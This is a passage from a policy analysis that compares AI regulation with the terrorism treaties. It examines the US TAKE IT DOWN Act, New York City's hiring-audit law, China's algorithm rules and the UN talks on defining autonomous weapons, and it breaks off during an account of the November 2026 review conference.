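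Most writers on AI governance draw lessons from fields other than terrorism. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, from electricity to an alien mind, but the terrorism treaties are not among them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. A volume from Microsoft considers ICAO and the FATF, along with bodies for nuclear energy, physics and climate science. ICAO and the FATF both played a part in the history of terrorism law, but the volume treats them as models for an institution.

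Analogies with other fields can mislead. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, complain that many proposals for AI institutions skip the details of treaty design and rely on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies", which may lead states to copy an unsuitable institution. An analogy can also steer people towards one kind of remedy. In a 2011 experiment cited by the Institute for Law & AI review, people who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures than those who read about it as a "beast", though most in both groups preferred law and order. A comparison with terrorism could likewise make AI look like a matter for police and prosecutors.

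In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) defends drawing lessons from unlike cases. She reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that many of their lessons don't require the two to be similar. For example, it is useful to learn that nuclear inspections would work badly for software. This defence is fair as long as whoever makes the comparison says which lessons fail and why.

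### What the two subjects share

People fight over the labels "terrorist" and "AI" because the labels have consequences. A government condemns a group by calling it terrorist, and a regulator may impose costs on a company by calling its product AI. The Institute for Law & AI review describes such terms as a legal "sorter", and notes that social media firms have resisted the name "media companies" for this reason.

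But the word "AI" can also confer prestige and suggest technical sophistication, as Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. A lender may therefore advertise its credit score as AI to investors and tell its regulator that the score is ordinary statistics, whereas hardly anyone wants to be called a terrorist. The dispute over AI is also largely about the cost of compliance, which lawmakers can reduce by delaying or lightening the duties. They have no similar way to soften an accusation of terrorism. These differences probably help explain why the OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe could settle on nearly the same definition of AI, while the general treaty on terrorism is still a draft.

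A shared definition has drawbacks in both fields. Greene (2017), in *Defining Terrorism*, argues from British law that a single definition of terrorism is invariably broad because it has to accommodate the lowest common denominator. The European Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA (2021), makes the related complaint that the term "AI" can cover anything "from thermostats to 'terminators'". It adds that using one word for such varied applications makes people seem to disagree more than they do. Someone who wants strict rules for AI and someone who wants none may be thinking of different machines. The case for giving each law its own scope clause therefore carries over well.

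States also exempt their own forces from rules on both terrorism and AI. Villalobos and Maas list exceptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention for national security and defence, private actors, and work done before a system is deployed. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, calls the treatment of companies a "get-out clause" and suspects that efforts at the UN may not produce a binding treaty.

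Yet states adopted the AI convention with its exemption for defence, whereas a dispute over exemptions has held up the general treaty on terrorism for more than twenty years. One likely reason is that the AI convention keeps the exemption out of the definition, so a military drone can be an AI system and still fall outside the treaty, and no government loses face. Drafters of AI rules can follow this example by putting exemptions in the scope clause. That won't help in talks on autonomous weapons, because those talks are about the armed forces.

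Finally, governments can condemn particular acts while they dispute the category. Saul thinks most states would at least call the "political killing of civilians in peacetime" terrorism. The nearest equivalent in AI is sexual imagery of children, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which targets AI models that generate it. Governments agree much less on what else to condemn. They want banks to use AI to assess borrowers and hospitals to use it to read scans, and argue only about the safeguards. Hatz also reports that many scholars see no consensus on the gravest risks of AI comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Starting with the acts that all states condemn is still sound, but it addresses a smaller part of the problem in AI than it did in terrorism.

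### An act and a tool

Terrorism is something people do, whereas AI is a technology that people use lawfully far more often than not. Waller, a researcher on digital government, argues that the founders of AI coined the term for a field of study, like "physics" or "biology", and that later writers mistook it for the name of a thing. He wants regulators to focus on actions that may harm people, whatever technology is involved.

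This difference strengthens the case for narrow rules in one respect. Terrorism laws are partly meant to express condemnation, so their drafters can't easily drop the word "terrorism". But a law against discrimination in hiring works just as well without mentioning AI.

The lesson that naming an act is enough applies less well to AI. The Hague Convention could simply describe hijacking because states wanted to stop all of it. A law on software that looks for tumours has to permit the software and specify how well it must work, which takes far more agreement. Lawmakers often leave that standard out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in the EU and nineteen countries, none of them home to a developer of the most advanced models. Most of the provisions name a kind of test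 without stating a threshold, a benchmark or what counts as failure.

The best precedent among the terrorism treaties may be the one on plastic explosives. Because these explosives have lawful uses, the treaty requires them to contain a detectable marker instead of banning them. The EU has adopted a similar idea for AI. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, since August 2026 it has required providers to mark AI-generated content.

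### A boundary that moves

Terrorism is hard to define mainly for political reasons, but even people who share the same politics may be unable to say what "AI" covers. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that people shift between using the term to mean methods, single models, applications, infrastructure and imagined future systems, and that these may have no common nature to define. The confusion also appears in national laws, where South Korea and Kazakhstan, unlike the EU, define AI by its imitation of human thinking.

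The contrast with terrorism is one of degree. The dispute over credit scoring was about money as well as statistics, and terrorism changes too. The National (2025) reported that Tom Clementi, the head of Pool Re, which reinsures British insurers against terrorist attacks, wanted the definition reviewed because attacks had become less sophisticated. Still, the harm usually remains recognisable when the method of attack changes, as when an attacker kills bystanders with a lorry instead of a bomb.

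Technical terms can fail more completely. The Institute for Law & AI review calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal term stops matching the purpose of the law. In the 1990s, American export controls set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that did not allow for computers improving. The Outer Space Treaty had a similar gap, and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, placing them "in orbit".

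A carefully drafted scope clause can last for decades, as the 1970 definition of hijacking did, but this lesson carries over less well to AI. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that laws describe what a system does instead of how it works, and leave the detail to delegated standards, guidance and periodic reviews, which officials can update without amending the statute. The drawback is that officials then decide much of what the law covers. Much can depend on a single paragraph of their guidance, as with the Commission's guidance on logistic regression.

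### A fugitive and a product on sale

Most of the sectoral conventions deal with individuals who have already committed a crime or tried to, whereas much AI regulation sets rules for companies to follow before anyone comes to harm. Suppose a company in Corvia sells hospitals in Belmark a program that misses tumours in older patients. Nobody has fled, and there may have been no crime. Extraditing the company's director to Belmark would not stop the hospitals from using the program. Belmark needs the power to test the program before it goes on sale, to demand corrections and to take it off the market.

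The duty to extradite or prosecute therefore does little about a faulty product. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) instead propose that an international body certify countries whose rules for advanced AI meet a minimum standard. Other countries would bar imports from uncertified countries and could also refuse to export specialised hardware to them. The proposal borrows from ICAO, the FATF and the UN's shipping agency. Here the terrorism record does offer a lesson, though it comes from outside the criminal treaties. ICAO's security standards and the FATF's ratings work through airports and banks, which are limited in number and which governments can inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that companies renting out computing power could fill the role that banks do, and that the FATF's model could align such rules across countries without a formal treaty. It concedes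 that this would miss anyone who owns the hardware.

AI law may be less preventive than this contrast implies. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions address how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law. But these figures reflect lawmakers' progress so far, and they don't make extradition any more useful against a product.

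The model used in terrorism treaties still works for deliberate crimes. If someone in Belmark uses AI to make sexual images of children and flees to Corvia, Belmark needs Corvia to have a duty to extradite or prosecute, and the treaty imposing that duty need not define AI. The model works less well when a machine causes harm that nobody intended. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) reports that in December 2019 a committee of the Council of Europe told a working group to study a possible treaty on AI and criminal law. The study, finished in 2020, focused particularly on liability for automated driving. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, there may be nobody who intended harm, whereas the offences of hijacking and bombing depend on intent.

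AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, widen this gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, for people who set agents to work despite commonly known risks. It would still require proof of intent for those who knowingly bypass safeguards, and it would make developers liable for systemic risks. A treaty like this could keep the cooperation rules of the terrorism conventions, but it would need new offences, and states may be less willing to extradite someone for carelessness than for murder.

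### Years and months

States took about two years to write the hijacking convention and seven to write the one on nuclear terrorism. AI can change while rules for it are being drafted. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the Act the EU adopted in 2024 had a chapter on these models.

One lesson from terrorism is that states can fill gaps one treaty at a time, after events reveal them. That lesson is weaker for AI because a treaty on a particular kind of AI system could take effect after developers had replaced it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some experts consider new treaties infeasible in the short to medium term and prefer voluntary codes, recommendations and standards. These are quicker to write, but a company or state can ignore them.

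Treaties can be updated, however. Luccioni and LaCroix point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. States adopted it while the science was still developing, and expert panels regularly assessed progress and proposed amendments well into the 2010s. National laws can also change faster than treaties. The EU, for example, amended the AI Act two years after adopting it.

Speed also matters more for rules that target a technology than for rules that target a harm. A limit on a particular type of model may need revision with every generation of models, but a ban on publishing faked intimate images of someone without their consent does not, because the injury is the same whichever program made the picture.

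## How have laws on single uses of AI fared?

Several laws regulate particular uses of AI without relying on a general definition of it. The United States made it a crime in May 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, and China has issued a series of rules on online algorithms since 2022. The records of these laws differ, largely because different people decide what each law covers.

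### Faked intimate images in the United States

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate picture of an identifiable person that looks real to a reasonable person and was made with software, "machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means". Because the list ends with a catch-all, a court never has to decide whether a program counts as AI. A realistic picture made by pasting a colleague's face onto a nude photograph in an ordinary picture editor is a digital forgery, and so is one made with a "nudify" app, which uses AI to undress people in photographs.

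The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish the picture online or to threaten to publish it, but not to make it. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show, among other things, that she did not consent and that the publisher meant to harm her or did harm her.

The definition covers only pictures that look real, so it leaves out cartoons and crude collages, however humiliating they are. It does not mention labels, and a publisher might argue that a fake with a visible "made with AI" label falls outside it. A court could reject that argument because the picture still looks real and anyone can crop the label off.

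Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove intimate pictures within 48 hours of a valid request, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports. To have a fake nude of herself removed from a video-sharing site, a student must send a signature, enough information to locate the picture, her contact details and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Neither she nor the site has to find out which software made the picture, or even whether it is fake, because the duty covers real photographs too.

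The site must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recommends hashing, according to the National Law Review. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets software recognise the picture when someone uploads it again. But someone who crops the picture before reposting it can argue that the copy is no longer identical, so the student may have to send another request.

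Some critics worry more that platforms will remove lawful pictures. The Act penalises a platform for failing to remove a picture but not for removing too much, so a cautious platform may delete a picture whenever somebody complains about it.

The FTC wrote to major platforms on 11 May 2026 to remind them of the deadline. On 19 May, it announced that it had begun enforcing the removal duty and had opened a complaints website (FTC, 2026). It also sent warning letters to twelve nudify websites that month. The template for these letters mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but adds that the letter is not a formal finding that the site has broken the law.

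The letters also show a possible dispute over which sites the removal duty covers. It applies to a "covered platform", which roughly means a service where users post content or one that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images. A nudify site with a public gallery fits that description. A site that makes the picture and returns it privately to the customer fits less well, since it has published nothing for a victim to ask it to remove. Warning letters are weak evidence of the law's effect, because they don't measure how often platforms remove pictures in time.

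The 2025 Act does not expressly let victims sue. A 2022 federal law lets them sue over real intimate images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled, according to *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an analysis from the National Association of Attorneys General. The 2025 Act has separate offences for real and forged images, which suggests that Congress saw them as different. But it also defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the phrase the 2022 law uses. The uncertainty comes from how these two narrow laws interact, and a definition of AI would not resolve it.

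### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

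The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how the audit works. The auditor divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied, and then computes:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

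In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.98. American employment lawyers use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

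An audit can also hide differences, because the department allows a vendor to combine data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that this blurs distinctions between jobs. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs. For each type of job, the less favoured sex has a ratio of 0.6. In the combined data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, which gives a ratio of 1.

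### How an employer can avoid an audit

The technical part of New York's definition has caused little trouble. Under the department's rule, this part covers methods that predict or classify and in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance. A logistic regression fitted to records of past hires would qualify, so New York has largely avoided the dispute European banks are having over credit scores.

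The difficulty lies in the words "substantially assist or replace", which concern the role of the human. The department decided that a tool does this only if the employer:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that rests on other factors, including human judgement

Data & Society, a research institute, objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that an earlier draft of the rule defined the tools too narrowly. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that the final rule appears to let employers use a tool without an audit in any way the definition doesn't cover.

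Suppose an employer rates applicants from 0 to 100 on three criteria. A software score counts for 40% of the total, a recruiter's rating for 30% and work experience for 30%. The software has the largest weight, so the employer needs an audit. If the employer reduces the software's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it no longer needs one.

The software may still decide who gets the job. For example, two applicants might have the same experience rating of 70, but get 80 and 78 from the recruiter and 90 and 40 from the software.

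| | Software (30%) | Recruiter (35%) | Experience (35%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 79.5 |
| Applicant B | 40 | 78 | 70 | 63.8 |

The software accounts for 15 of the 15.7 points between them. If recruiters give most people similar ratings while the software's scores vary widely, the software largely determines the ranking even though it has the smallest weight.

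Two employers can use the same program while only one of them needs an audit, depending on internal procedures that applicants cannot see.

### Few published audits

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers for published audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, with only 11 publishing both. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market, such as shops.

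A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may use no such tool, may be unaware of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

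Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published audit could serve as evidence in a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the theoretical maximum fine, which a companion study puts at $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for that study said that many of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

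Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited. The law does not require audits of human recruiters, so these employers may have replaced one unexamined source of bias with another.

### The state audits the city

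In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

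The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for advice.

Six months earlier, the department's commissioner had told the city council about the underlying problem, which was that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for enforcing the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

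Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm offers help with such audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. The department promised to route complaints properly and to use technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

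The city's approach changed in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The city council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In October, Levine set out a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But the exemptions will remain as long as the department keeps its 2023 rule.

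### China's successive rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has led the drafting of a separate rule for each new kind of service. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, a legal overview, describes these rules as additions to broader laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

| In force | What it covers | What it added |
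|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | algorithms that recommend, rank, filter, schedule or generate online content | a way to turn off personalised recommendations; limits on charging people different prices; a register of algorithms |
| January 2023 | "deep synthesis", meaning generated or altered text, voices, faces and scenes | consent from people whose faces or voices users edit; labels on content that could mislead the public |
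| August 2023 | services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China | duties to use lawful training data and to improve its quality |
| September 2025 | labelling of AI-generated content | hidden labels in a file's metadata; a duty on platforms to check for them |

China's rules overlap a good deal. An app that puts a user's face into film clips and recommends the results to other users would fall under four of them. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms would apply because the app ranks clips and because the rule's list of algorithms includes those that generate content. The deep synthesis rule would apply because the app alters faces, and the generative AI rule because it produces video for the public. The operator would also have to label each clip under the 2025 rule.

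These duties mostly fit together because the later rules refer back to the earlier ones. The generative AI rule requires companies to use the register created in 2022 and the labels already required for deep synthesis. The 2025 rule defines the companies it covers by reference to the three earlier texts. The drafters could therefore add a duty without first agreeing on a new definition of AI, but a company has to read four documents to learn what it must do.

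The generative AI rule deliberately exempts organisations that do not offer their service to the public in China, so it doesn't cover a bank that gives a chatbot only to its own staff. The duties to register and undergo a security assessment depend on a much vaguer test, which is whether a service can influence public opinion or mobilise society. A company can't easily avoid this test by changing a percentage in its procedures. If it decides that its chatbot has no such influence and officials disagree, they can order it to stop the service, so registering is safer. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

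A register shows whether companies comply with a formality, but not whether fewer people suffer from scams or unfair prices. The vagueness of the Chinese rules also gives officials great power over speech. Services must uphold "core socialist values", a test that the government can stretch to silence criticism. The rules are therefore hard to avoid partly for reasons that other countries should not want to copy.

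China has also been planning a general AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. In March 2026, the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The following month, an official in the legislature's research office published his views on a future law in an academic journal. MLex interpreted them as a sign of a "tailored approach" in *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

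MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported in May that the cabinet planned to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. Under the same agenda, the cabinet also plans to speed up separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and major uses of AI. This suggests that China intends to keep making narrow rules whether or not it adopts a general law. The existing narrow rules may also have made a general law less urgent, because they already let the government control the services that concern it most.

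### Was the problem the definition or the enforcement?

The American wording on deepfakes has held up best on what counts as AI, although it is the newest and has faced little testing. One reason is that a victim can usually check the main conditions by looking at whether the picture shows her, is intimate and looks real. She also knows whether she consented. The 1970 definition of hijacking likewise rested on facts a court could check.

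In New York, whether the law applies depends on facts in the employer's own files, and the employer would have to pay for an audit. A rejected applicant does not know that a program scored her, let alone how much weight the score had. This helps explain why the city received only two complaints. The low number does not show that employers obey the law, because applicants who cannot recognise a violation are unlikely to report one.

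Poor enforcement and poor wording affected different employers. The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and missed most of the potential violations, so better staff and procedures could have caught more of them. But checking those companies more carefully would not have reached employers that had published no audit because they considered themselves outside the law.

Sources disagree about how far stricter enforcement could reach those other employers. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, officials could demand to know how much weight employers give the software and find those that had misread the rule. They still could not act against an employer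 that had lowered the weight to 30%, because it would be complying.

The weak results come from both the law's wording and its enforcement, but the wording limits what enforcement can achieve. The department could remove much of the problem by covering any software score that an employer uses to rank or reject applicants, however much the score counts in the decision. An employer could then escape the rule only by giving up the score. The change would also bring in some trivial tools, such as a spreadsheet that adds up test marks, unless the rule kept its condition that a computer helps to choose the inputs or weights.

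Another option is to rely on laws that apply to every method of hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Civil Rights Act of 1964, argues that the Act already sets the right test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. The Act's disparate impact provisions cover practices that exclude a protected group without a good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

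An employer cannot escape the Act by changing the weight of a score. But somebody has to notice and prove the disparity, and Burrows says the Trump administration is attacking this part of the law. Published audits could supply evidence of the disparity, so in principle the two kinds of law would work well together.

### Do narrow laws create conflicting duties?

A common objection to the piecemeal approach is that companies face many laws, each with its own definitions and duties. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an "increasingly complex compliance landscape" for employers in California, and many large employers there also hire in New York. The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves state takedown laws in force, so a platform may have to follow several removal procedures for the same picture.

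Most of these laws overlap without conflicting. If one law gives a platform 48 hours to remove a picture and another gives it 72, the platform can obey both by removing the picture within 48. The overlap does add costs, which probably weigh most on small companies that cannot afford specialist lawyers.

Local Law 144 fits even less well with discrimination law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that New York State has amended its human rights law to address disparate impact, while the city tells employers that they need not act on the results of a bias audit. If an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants, an employer can obey the city's law by publishing the figure and changing nothing, but this gives a rejected applicant useful evidence for a claim under the state's law. Hiding the audit would break the city's law but may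 spare the employer a larger lawsuit.

An agreed definition of AI would not remove this conflict, because the conflict doesn't come from a difference in how the two laws define the tool. Lawmakers could instead protect employers from liability for what an audit reveals, at least for a limited period while they correct the problem. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered such protection. The protection would have to be narrow, since a broad version would let an employer discriminate freely once it had published its audit results.

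The usual reply to the objection is that no single national law is available. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report from New York City's elected Public Advocate, says that states and cities are "navigating the regulatory landscape on their own" because the United States has no comprehensive law. This is a good reason to legislate locally, but it doesn't reduce what the conflicts cost companies.

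Drafters can reduce the burden by reusing one another's terms. New York's Local Law 25 takes its definition of "algorithmic tool" from another section of the city's code, and China's labelling rule takes its scope from earlier rules. Sharing terms is easier in China, where the same regulator led the work on all four rules. American cities, states and Congress answer to different voters, and each can change a shared definition without consulting the others.

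## Does the definition problem return in talks on autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person directing each attack. The international talks on these weapons are a useful test of the piecemeal approach because they deal with only one military use of AI. If AI is hard to define mainly because it is so broad, states should find it easier to define a single kind of weapon. In September 2026, after twelve years of talks, states agreed on a working description, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

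### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or that armies cannot reliably aim at military targets. It is a framework convention, so the treaty sets broad duties and agreements called protocols supply the detail. It has five protocols so far, including one from 1995 that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently.

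The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. The rule reassures major military powers that might otherwise stay away, but it also lets any of them weaken a text that nearly everyone else supports.

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

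The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft in 2024, and delegates worked from successive versions of it for the rest of the period. They adopted the final report on 4 September 2026.

### Competing descriptions

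The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, broadly describes autonomous weapons as any that can select and attack targets without human intervention, as the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* explains. A 2023 US Defense Department directive is similar, but refers to intervention by an "operator". The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person.

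In 2018 China proposed a much narrower description, covering only weapons that are lethal, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn beyond what humans expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict them.

The expert group's own description of autonomous weapons changed during the talks. The table draws on comments by the campaign group Article 36 (2024), the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) and paragraph 25 of the final report. To "engage" a target means to attack it.

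| Version | What the weapon can do | Whose intervention it does without | Must it be able to kill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | select and engage a target after activation | a human operator | no such condition |
| December 2025 | identify, select and engage a target | a human operator, in those tasks | no such condition |
| September 2026 | identify, select and engage a target | "a human being operating the system" | yes |

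None of the three versions mentions AI. Both an old gun that follows fixed rules and a drone with a neural network can meet them. The group therefore never had to decide which techniques count as AI, the question that has occupied European banks.

Delegates argued about other words instead. At a session on 1 September, Israel and Greece wanted the description to refer to lethal force, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Belgium feared this would exclude weapons that do not kill directly, such as cyber weapons, and Denmark pointed out that the law of war does not use lethality as a test. The compromise requires that a weapon be capable of attacking "in a way that results in loss of life", but still covers it when an army uses it without killing anyone.

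### One gun under different wordings

Suppose the navy of Arland, the invented country from the hijacking example, fits a ship with an automatic gun against incoming missiles. Once a sailor switches it on, the radar finds fast-moving objects, the computer picks out those heading for the ship, and the gun fires before anyone could approve the shot. Some anti-missile systems already work entirely on their own, according to Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*. Arland's gun has never hit a person, but it could shoot down a crewed helicopter.

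Under the drafts of July 2024 and December 2025, the gun is an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks missiles by itself. It also meets the September 2026 description because it could kill the helicopter's crew. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Such a test would probably have excluded the gun, since Arland bought it to stop missiles. The chair said for the record that the group did not adopt those proposals, and added, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing" (United Nations transcript).

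Arland might now change the software so that the gun ignores anything large or slow enough to carry people, then argue that the gun is no longer capable of killing. A rival could reply that a technician can restore the old software in an afternoon. The agreed wording does not settle this dispute.

Meeting the description would not make the gun illegal. The December 2025 draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also recommends measures to keep weapons under human judgement and control, such as limiting the area and duration of an operation and providing a way to switch the weapon off in time. A gun that protects a ship on the open sea could satisfy most of this with little change. As with the EU's definition of AI, a broad description does limited harm when the duties attached to it apply only in some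 cases.

### Choosing a target or a kind of target

A subparagraph excludes some systems when the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen the target themselves. Norway's delegate gave the example of an order to attack a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. An officer who gives a drone this order has chosen a specific group of targets, so the drone falls outside the description. If she instead tells it to attack any enemy tank it finds in a valley, the drone falls within the description because she has chosen only a category and it picks the individual tanks.

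One proposal would have required the officer to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. Suppose she chooses the convoy at noon, and the drone circles until two o'clock, when the tanks have stopped beside a school. The addition would bring the drone inside the description. Israel opposed it, arguing that the human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. On that view, the drone stays outside the description.

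China objected that the addition would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. Since the First World War, armies have used weapons that the target can set off, and nobody can decide in advance when such an attack will happen. Singapore doubted that an officer could determine the circumstances of an attack either, and suggested that she take the anticipated circumstances into account. When the chair explained the subparagraph before its adoption, he referred only to who had determined the targets.

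This exclusion fits badly with the capability test. The same drone can search the valley for targets freely or follow one convoy, and its status depends on the order it was given. An investigator who finds the wreckage may be unable to find out what that order was. New York's hiring law has the same weakness, since whether it applies depends on how much weight an employer privately gives to a score.

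Sari raises a different problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. This excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text refers to weapons and components "operating together". The chair considered the meaning unchanged, but Sari thinks the new phrase could cover a much looser network, in which different sensors may find the target each day, so nobody can list the parts of the "system" in advance.

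The description also misses some uses of AI that raise similar concerns. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the group's draft did not cover software that recommends targets to a human, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An army could keep a weapon outside the rules by having an officer approve each recommendation, even if she has only a few seconds to decide. It is uncertain whether such an approval counts as human "intervention" because, as the Lieber Institute notes, states understand that word differently.

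### The conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
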